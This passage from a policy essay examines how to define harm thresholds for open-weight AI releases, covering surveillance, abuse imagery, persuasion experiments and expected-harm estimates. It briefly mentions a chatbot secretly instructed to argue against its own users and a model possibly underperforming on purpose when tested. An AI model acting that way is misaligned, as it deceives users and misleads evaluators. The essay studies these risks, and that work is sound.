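Counting rights breaches, the obvious way to measure harm from surveillance, ignores how serious each breach is. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) classes both increased surveillance and disproportionate imprisonment as loss of liberty, which it treats as a harm to individuals and to society, but a simple count would give a glance at someone's messages the same weight as a year in prison. The count also depends on whose law applies. If a government legalises reading messages before it starts doing so, the number of breaches under national law falls to zero while the harm stays the same. International human rights law would be a better standard, although Smuha warns that it mostly protects individuals, and often no single right corresponds to the harm done to society. Citizens who stop criticising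 the government because it might be reading their messages have lost something important, but few could show a court which right it had breached.

Erosion is the hardest of the four to measure. The benefits office could record how often staff reject the model's recommendation, but if the rate dropped from 10% to 1%, no one could tell from the rate alone whether the model had improved or the staff had stopped checking. Smuha points out that when officials have a large backlog, a thorough review can come to seem like mere delay. For whole countries, she suggests breaking an abstract interest into parts that experts can assess, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. Such an index can show that a country's courts are getting worse, but not that a particular model is responsible, and the evidence would arrive years too late for anyone to withhold the weights.

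Existing rules largely leave out erosion. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks* argues that EU rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and so do not cover the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. Tse and colleagues deliberately omit systemic and loss-of-control risks from their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these risks worse than selling access does. That seems right for the benefits office, whose staff could rely on a closed model just as heavily and with no more care.

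Smuha's proposals draw on environmental law, which also deals with gradual, shared harm. They include public impact assessments, an agency that monitors effects on society, and a right to challenge public decisions without proof of personal injury. These measures mainly concern the organisations that use AI and the public bodies that oversee them. They look more promising for gradual societal harm than any release threshold, since the extent of that harm depends so much on how people use a model.

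### Sexual abuse imagery as a test

AI-generated sexual imagery is a good test of a definition of harm because it harms many people without a mass-casualty event. It includes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of adults, such as fake nudes of a classmate or colleague. Unlike the referendum and benefits office examples, it is already widespread, and most of it is made with open-weight models.

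*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to 2022. That April, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 through its own service, after filtering sexual content from the training data and blocking explicit requests. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which it had trained on poorly filtered web data that included abuse material. Within weeks, the tool DreamBooth let users teach such a model a person's appearance from three to five photographs.

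The available figures all show growth, but they measure different things. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, a total that also covers related offences such as AI-written grooming guides. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material and has it removed, counts individual images and videos. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. About 3,440 of these were videos, a rise of 26,362% according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), which implies only 13 the year before. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that IWF analysts found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

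None of these figures measures the number of victims. One child may appear in hundreds of images, and one image may circulate for years after it is first removed. The totals also depend on how thoroughly analysts search, and analysts don't see images that never leave the creator's computer. Traffic to websites that sell fake nudes hints at the scale. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 24 million unique visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. If only one visitor in 100 made a picture of one person, and each chose a different person, there would have been 240,000 victims that month.

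Yet the definitions used for powerful models barely cover this harm. No single incident kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property, and making such images is not among the three kinds of conduct in SB 53. Many of the models are also too small for the rules to cover, whatever harm they do. NTIA notes that Stable Diffusion 1.5, which users have adapted to make abuse material, has 860 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The federal study of open weights covered models with at least 10 billion, more than eleven times as many. Lawmakers had weapons and hacking in mind when they chose size as a proxy for danger, and it is the wrong proxy for harm from imagery.

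The images also harm people who do not appear in them. NTIA warns that large volumes of synthetic material can overwhelm the police and moderators who investigate abuse, presumably leaving them less time for children who need rescuing. Fake intimate images can discredit women who are politicians, journalists or human rights defenders, and the prospect of becoming a target may keep others out of public life. These are societal harms in Smuha's sense, and counting images would not measure them.

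One could set the threshold as a number of people, such as 1,000 depicted without consent in a year. Almost any capable image model would probably exceed it if the developer took no precautions, so it would barely distinguish between models. It would also imply that 999 victims are tolerable, whereas UK law treats even one abuse image as a crime if viewers could not tell it from a photograph. Banning every model that someone could adapt to make such images would be too strict, because it would rule out most open-weight image models.

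Kamachee and colleagues point towards a better rule based on precautions. They accept that no defence is perfect, but conclude that filtering the training data and adding safeguards after training would make misuse substantially harder. They also show that few companies would need to act. Variants of one family of video models, Wan 2.x, made up 62% of the search results for sexual content across CivitAI, the main site for sharing such models, and an archive of that site. Wan variants also made up 41% of the other results, so these shares don't prove that Wan is unusually prone to misuse. But they do suggest that one developer's precautions could affect a large part of the problem.

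### How current rules treat manipulation

No such agreement exists on manipulation. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must always assess it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists it as one of the Code's four specified risks, together with weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Developers must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but the Code sets no threshold for the number of people affected or the degree of distortion.

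The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the inclusion of manipulation but called the wording too vague, particularly on elections and civic participation. It also objected that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under the heading of manipulation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says benchmarks for systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, are still being developed, so European developers must assess this risk without yet having an agreed way to measure it.

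OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. The new version tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Most of the societal harms described here would fail at least one of these tests, usually measurability or speed. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means, such as banning political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. These measures do not cover copies of its open-weight models that campaigners run themselves.

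Google DeepMind (2026) has added what it calls an exploratory capability threshold for harmful manipulation, and has tested models including Gemini 3 Pro against it. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The threshold therefore doesn't cover fake news sites or large volumes of social media posts. DeepMind doesn't define "severe" here or in its other thresholds.

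The framework by Tse and colleagues has the strictest consequence for open weights. They adopt red lines from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, including one on large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. If a model crosses that line, the developer suspends the release until a new evaluation. They observe that a user who runs a model privately can remove the watermarks that identify its output as AI-generated, which makes a manipulation campaign harder to detect.

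Unusually, Tse and colleagues make the threshold depend on society's resilience, including how well public education has taught people to recognise misinformation. A model could therefore be acceptable in a resilient society but not in a fragile one. This is a reasonable way to think about harm, but it works poorly for open weights, because a developer applying it would have to set the threshold for the least resilient country in the world.

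### What two experiments found about persuasion

Whether manipulation belongs in a release rule depends partly on how much AI can change people's minds. The results of two 2026 studies on this question look contradictory.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or AI persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than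 the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

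*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which the researchers estimate would change about one vote in 100 in a referendum on the policy, with a margin of error that includes zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 votes in 100.

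The hidden persuasion had little effect partly because it was rare. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who received at least one such argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

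The results are compatible because AI is very persuasive when people discuss a subject with it, but they seldom do so unless a researcher pays them. Laboratory tests would measure the large effect, so a capability threshold based on them would probably overstate a model's influence in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators also measure how often persuasive content reaches people.

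### Influence is not the same as harm

Both studies measured influence rather than harm. Few people would call Save the Children's donors victims. A participant who changed her mind about a policy after reading 37 claims may have been misled or may have learned something. In Smuha's terms, a change of opinion is a harm only if someone wrongfully set back an interest, and a rating from 0 to 100 doesn't measure that.

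Ranking cases by effect size can put the less serious one first. The open conversation about basic income had ten times the effect of the hidden instructions, yet secretly telling a chatbot to argue against its users would be much worse than offering them a debate. Changes in overall public opinion would be no better as a measure, because each chatbot argued against its own user's view, so supporters and opponents moved in opposite directions. If a company did this to a whole country, polls might show little change even though it had tried to manipulate every user.

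The findings on false claims bear more directly on harm. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that whether participants thought the model had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong. A campaigner who instructs a model to lie would therefore lose little persuasive power. Counting the people who come to believe something false would measure harm better than counting changed opinions, though somebody would have to decide what is false.

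How long the effect lasts also matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for most political opinions, because people have time to hear the other side, but less so for a vote held the next day, whose result may stand for years.

A very small effect can also decide a vote. In the referendum described earlier, suppose three million of the ten million voters used a chatbot with hidden instructions to favour the no side, and 1% of them switched from yes to no. That is 30,000 votes, enough to reverse the result. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects of this size could matter in a close election, although they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. The harm in such a case depends mostly on how close the vote is, which evaluators cannot learn by testing the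 model.

Neither study tested the manipulation that open weights would most obviously help, in which a campaign runs thousands of fake accounts that start conversations with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to talk, and Velez and colleagues studied a chatbot that people used for other purposes. Velez's team did test one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, in a separate experiment on basic income. A single conversation with it moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5. Open-weight models can evidently persuade people, but it is not known how many strangers would reply to fake accounts, or for how long.

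### Whether to include harms that are hard to count

The main argument for including societal harm is that leaving it out biases policy towards sudden disasters. Deaths from an explosion are easy to count, so a definition limited to deaths and financial losses directs testing and safeguards towards explosions, while harms that build up slowly get little attention however large they become. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability favour sudden harms in this way. The definitions in SB 53 and the company policies still don't cover abuse imagery, which suggests that the bias leaves real harm unaddressed.

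The opposing worry is that a rule against models that "erode public discourse" would let officials decide which influences on public debate are unhealthy, a decision in which they have a stake. A government could block a model for criticizing the ruling party and describe the decision as protecting democracy. *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, From the New World's commentary on NTIA's report, puts politicization first among its concerns. It describes the embarrassment over Google's Gemini, which refused to depict white people, as many people's first memory of AI policy. The commentary is plainly partisan, but its concern applies whichever party is in office.

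Including societal harm could also make a threshold impossible to test. A developer can at least try to estimate whether a model would help someone kill 50 people, but nobody could predict whether it will significantly reduce trust in courts, or prove after the release that it had. A restriction on persuasive ability would be easier to test, but it would also restrict good uses. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than their own open conversation had.

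Among the four kinds of harm, these objections are strongest for manipulation and slow erosion, where the evidence about effects is weakest and the temptation to abuse the rule is greatest. An official can count people who lack water, or people who appear in fake intimate images, without judging anyone's opinions, so there is little reason to exclude either. Surveillance is harder to quantify, but courts have long experience of deciding whether a state has violated privacy or imprisoned someone unjustly.

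Legislators could reduce the danger by defining manipulation by the method used, regardless of which side benefits. Hidden instructions, fake identities and deliberate falsehoods would count, but open argument would not, however persuasive. This works best for hosted chatbots. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors can send a chatbot the same questions over time and notice when its answers become more political. An auditor who did this with downloadable weights would learn only how the model behaves before a campaigner gives it instructions. Much of the wrongdoing in a campaign run on open weights would lie in those instructions and in the fake accounts, neither of which exists when the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

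## From the size of a harm to expected harm

A threshold based only on the size of a harm would block nearly every capable model, because almost any of them has a tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. A model that explains school chemistry might teach a future poisoner something useful, just as a textbook might.

A rule that considers only severity can also be too lax. One model might have a 1 in 10 million chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, and another might have a 1 in 5 chance each year of enabling one that kills 40. A developer that asked only whether the deaths could exceed 50 would withhold the first model and release the second.

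Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, or by the number of times it happens in a year, and added up across all the harms. The first model's expected harm is 0.001 deaths a year, or an average of one death every thousand years, and the second model's is eight deaths a year.

This average doesn't show how the deaths are distributed. Eight expected deaths a year could mean eight separate killings every year, or one attack every 10,000 years that kills 80,000 people. Anyone who thinks the single attack is worse needs a measure that distinguishes the two cases.

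### Frequency limits in industrial safety

Safety regulators often use an F/N curve, which shows, for each number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least that many people. They add a limit line that slopes downwards, and an activity is acceptable only if its whole curve stays below the line.

The slope of the line shows how much worse one large accident is than several small ones. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear limit under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The table compares this limit with a line that holds expected deaths constant.

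| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit with constant expected deaths | Dutch yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Other industries offer little guidance on what likelihood of harm to accept from AI. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. These limits differ partly because they cover different activities. The highest is for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, and the lowest is for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

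It would also be hard to show that an AI model met any of these limits. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail and estimate how often each happens. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) argues that this approach works poorly for general-purpose AI, because people use these systems in open-ended settings and nobody can specify all their failures in advance.

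The idea of two limits transfers more easily to AI. In many industries, risk above an upper limit is unacceptable and risk below a lower one needs no further action. Between them, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The three zones that Tse and colleagues propose for open-weight models have a similar structure. But a factory operator can keep improving safety equipment for decades, whereas a developer of open-weight models must do most of the work of reducing risk before publishing the weights.

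### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds rather than to decide releases directly. To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, a company maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm.

One benefit of expressing expected harms in the same unit is that a company can check whether its capability thresholds are consistent. If it sets each threshold separately, it might tolerate 100 expected deaths a year from hacking and only one from biological weapons without noticing the difference.

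Koessler and colleagues want the estimate to inform the company's decision without dictating it. A company might keep a capability threshold even if the estimated risk is too high, because the capability has large benefits or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. If a company also compares a release's estimated risk directly with a risk threshold, exceeding the threshold might lead it to notify the board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking the release.

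This flexibility is sensible while estimates are poor, but companies will find it easier to distrust an estimate that blocks a release than one that permits it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily bias the total towards a convenient answer. Companies should probably also have to publish their reasons for overriding an estimate.

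### How analysts build an estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method for making such estimates. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into measurable parts, and estimate the losses without AI. They then choose test results that indicate a model's ability, ask experts how each result would change the estimates, and combine the answers in a simulation. For misuse, the calculation has four factors:

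Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × loss per success

For example, if 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 120, the attempts per gang to 25 and the success rate to 6%, the expected loss rises to $180 million. Modest increases in three factors have together raised the total by 80%. A test of any single ability would probably not reveal this.

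*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimates that the best AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. Nine human experts assessed one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other scenarios, the estimates came from a language model playing five security experts.

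In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The groups mostly agreed about probabilities but differed about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. This may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, and the narrower ranges left very large losses out of the average.

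The European Union's code of practice nevertheless requires developers to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report that there is no consensus on what those methods are.

### A worked estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues use this approach to estimate how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add under different forms of access. They combine the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker into a single number of attempts, N. With P as the probability of success, h as the loss per success, and s as an exposure factor for the form of access, the calculation is:

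- Expected harm from one kind of attack = N × P × h
- Added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI, summed over all kinds of attack
- Added harm under a given form of access = s × added harm under public access

They start from the estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide and divide it among ten kinds of attack. The phishing share, for example, is $80 billion, from 80 million attempts of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. They assume that public access to the model adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these succeed. The 1.92 million extra successes cost $19.2 billion. They also assume that existing attackers carry on as before, so subtracting the baseline removes the losses those attackers cause.

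| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Success rate of extra attempts | Loss per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
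| Ransomware, large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Unknown flaws in well-defended organisations | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $63 million |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $175 million |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |
| National-scale compromise | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $2 million |
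| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of its level under public access. With the low estimate of $100 billion for worldwide cybercrime, the added harm is a fifth as large, $13.6 billion, and exposure would have to fall to about 7.4% of that level.

The exposure factor is the product of four things: an attacker's chance of getting access, the share of the model's ability that remains available, how heavily the attacker can use it, and the chance of avoiding detection. Anterola and colleagues then add an allowance for leaks, such as stolen weights. Public access has a factor of 1. They assign open weights a factor of 2 because users can copy and retrain the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools.

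| Form of access | Exposure factor | Added harm a year, low baseline | Added harm a year, central baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion |
| API with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

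The factor for vetted customers is lowest for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, and highest for state-backed attackers, who can pose as legitimate users. A developer of open weights has no such checks to tighten. With a factor of 2, the developer could stay below $1 billion only by publishing a weaker model that would add less than $500 million a year behind a public API.

### Which inputs are assumptions

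The $500 billion total comes from outside research. The 60% success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues assumed nearly everything else, including the division into ten kinds of attack, the number of extra attempts and all the exposure factors. They acknowledge this and describe the results as illustrations that should not be used to decide whether to release a model.

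Some of these assumptions make the total too low. One is the odd idea that AI attracts new attackers but doesn't help existing ones. If existing attackers reached the same success rates as the newcomers in the first six kinds of attack, the added harm would be about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion.

Other assumptions make the estimate too high. The calculation leaves out defenders' use of AI, which is probably most effective against common attacks such as phishing. Anterola and colleagues show that even if defenders cancelled out all the harm from the first four kinds of attack, about $18 billion would remain. The 60% success rate may also be too high, because it comes from a simulated network rather than a real company. Multiplying Murray and colleagues' probabilities for each step of a ransomware attack gives only 8.4%, which would lower the total to about $52 billion.

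A bigger problem is that the calculation barely distinguishes Mythos from weaker models. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, mostly through phishing and fraud. That is about 50 times the $1 billion benchmark, and the public had already been using such models for months. The benchmark is 0.2% of $500 billion, so nearly any AI that helped criminals write more convincing emails would exceed it.

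Anterola and colleagues do not base their proposed capability threshold on the dollar figures. Under it, a company would add safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all, within a fixed computing budget. This is easier to check than a forecast of losses, and it separates Mythos from its predecessors. But the estimate of expected harm, which was supposed to inform the threshold, had little influence on it.

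The factor of 2 for open weights is especially uncertain. It is the same for amateurs and for states, although states should gain less from a download because they can often get access to a hosted model anyway. It also compares harm over only a single year. If a company closed its public API after a year, the added harm would stop at $67.9 billion, while five years of open weights at a constant rate would add $679 billion, ten times as much. The true ratio would be smaller, since defences improve and newer models replace old ones, but a yearly factor does not account for the fact that published weights cannot be withdrawn.

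### Why there is no number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried the same calculation for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, and stopped before reaching a total. For cyberattacks, analysts can compare their assumptions with records of breaches and losses. But there have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the death toll is hypothetical. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper bound on the risk so far. But it is little help in estimating how much risk a new model would add.

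Existing tests also measure the wrong stages of an attack. An attacker must get through several stages, from planning to release, and AI has so far helped most with planning. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and a 0.1% chance of completing everything else. A model that guaranteed a sound plan would raise the overall chance only from 0.05% to 0.1%. The estimate depends mainly on the practical stages, and Anterola and colleagues found no widely accepted test of AI's effect on them.

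The studies that come closest to measuring the whole process disagree or are too small to be conclusive. In a 2024 experiment, the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without the AI of the time. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 improved the scores of written laboratory protocols 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, but the company judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These trials had few participants and the published results lack margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance. A model may also deliberately perform worse if it detects that it is being tested.

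Declining to give a number was the right choice, but the lack of an estimate doesn't mean the risk is small. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are already weakening the practical barriers.

### The single-incident rule

A thousand separate ransomware attacks that each cost $2 million add up to $2 billion. Under SB 53, none of them counts as catastrophic, because each falls far short of the $1 billion threshold. Anterola and colleagues compare their yearly total with this threshold, but only as a rough reference point, and they acknowledge that the threshold applies to a single incident rather than a year of incidents.

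Only the last two kinds of attack in the first table cost more than $1 billion on average. Public access to the model would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of these two kinds a year, or one every 380 years. Open weights would double that rate, to one every 190 years. The same inputs put the yearly total of expected harm from public access at 68 times the benchmark, yet public access looks nearly harmless if only single incidents of more than $1 billion count.

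The second result is even less reliable than the first, because it depends on how much losses vary around the average. Attacks through software suppliers cost $500 million on average, and the table implies one extra success roughly every three years. If one in five of those cost more than $1 billion, there would be an extra qualifying incident every 14 years rather than every 380. Anterola and colleagues do not estimate this variation. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, very large losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

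The baseline for the largest attacks also looks wrong. The inputs imply that, even without AI, a normal year brings six infrastructure attacks that cost $3 billion each and slightly more than one attack as costly as NotPetya. The public record contains nothing close to this, although some losses from espionage may stay secret.

One reason to treat single large incidents separately is that they can overwhelm hospitals. They are also easier to investigate than a small rise in everyday crime. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds for AI developers may be especially justified where single events cause large-scale harm. A rule that added up every small loss would also cover any popular product that criminals find useful, such as email.

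However, industrial regulators rarely rely only on a limit for single events. Many also limit each person's yearly risk of death, commonly to 1 in a million, which covers frequent small accidents. SB 53 has no such limit. The industrial figure would not work for AI models because it suits people who live near a particular site. Applied to eight billion people, it would allow one model to cause 8,000 deaths a year.

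A better definition would set two limits, one on the frequency of very large incidents and one on the total harm per year. The yearly limit would also make it less important to decide what counts as one incident. If a thousand gangs use the same downloaded model in the same month, people could disagree about whether that is one incident or a thousand, but the yearly total is the same either way. However, the yearly limit would have to be well above $1 billion, or it would rule out nearly every useful model.

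### When probabilities are guesses and losses are permanent

One could object that expected harm is just guesswork presented as arithmetic. If nobody knows whether the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, multiplying it by a death toll doesn't remove the uncertainty.

But a company that avoids numbers is still guessing. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, where outsiders can't easily examine it. A stated probability at least lets critics see which input they dispute. When an estimate is poor, it makes sense to vary the inputs and see whether the decision changes. In the cyber calculation, the estimated harm from public access exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole range of baselines, so better crime statistics would not change that result, though a different assumption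 about extra attempts might.

Very small probabilities create another difficulty. A 1 in a billion chance of killing all eight billion people comes to eight expected deaths, the same as a 1 in 5 chance of killing 40. Few people would want a release decision to depend on whether the chance of killing everyone is 1 in a billion or 1 in 100 million, because no evidence could settle it. One response is to ignore probabilities below some minimum. Because small risks accumulate, any minimum should apply to the combined probability across all releases. For example, if 1,000 releases each carry an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, the combined chance is about 1%.

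Expected harm also leaves out benefits, which a decision to publish must weigh. Maritime regulators derived an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue misses gains such as scientific discoveries. Revenue would be an even worse measure for open weights, which developers often give away.

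A careful calculation can account for the objection about permanent losses, which is that an average treats reversible and irreversible mistakes alike. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion of benefits a year for five years, but there is a 10% chance that its misuse would cost $4 billion a year over the same period. Publishing the weights immediately has an expected value of $3 billion, which is $5 billion of benefits minus $2 billion of expected losses (10% of $20 billion).

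Now suppose the developer hosts the model for a year first, with the same benefits and misuse, and learns during that year whether the misuse is serious. If it is, the developer shuts the model down after a net loss of $3 billion. If not, it publishes the weights and society gets the full $5 billion. The expected value is $4.2 billion, so hosting first is better by $1.2 billion. If the developer learned nothing during the year, hosting first would have no advantage.

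This reasoning doesn't work for a pandemic, because misuse could cause one in the first year. For irreversible harms, Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety. If the acceptable yearly chance of an attack that causes a pandemic were 1%, and the true chance could be ten times the experts' best guess, the developer should withhold the model once the best guess exceeds 0.1%.

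## Counting only the harm that a release adds

When Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm from a model as capable as Mythos, they subtracted the cybercrime that would have happened anyway. Any decision to publish weights needs the same subtraction, because withholding a model prevents only the harm that its release would add, called the marginal risk. The size of the marginal risk depends heavily on how much harm one assumes would happen without the release.

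### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method based on threat modelling in computer security and applied it to two kinds of misuse, with very different results.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
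| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools | People have long used Photoshop, and one bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, and companies pay people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with open models | Many real cases, since users can adapt open models to depict a particular person |
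| Ease of defending against it | Fairly easy, because defenders can use AI too and know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to good tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing published models, however safe later ones are |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. They reached the conclusion about software flaws in February 2024, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability, so an analyst today would have to redo at least the last three steps.

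The method helps people find where they disagree. Two people can agree that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens and still disagree about whether it adds risk, because only one of them has checked whether a search engine finds the same information. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They judged the six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

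The method doesn't settle what a developer should do when evidence of added risk is missing, as it usually still is. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations don't make the comparison systematically. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, a developer who wants to publish a model well beyond anything already available should probably bear a heavier burden of proof than one who wants to publish a near copy.

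Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness, so it can't settle a release decision by itself. They add that it misses risks nobody has thought of yet.

### Why NTIA recommended monitoring

In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) made marginal risk the basis of US government advice on open weights. President Biden's executive order had commissioned the study. NTIA received 332 public comments, and commenters generally agreed that the government should look at marginal risks and benefits.

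NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technologies such as search engines. When the policy being considered would restrict weights, future models also had to add to the risk from weights that developers had already published.

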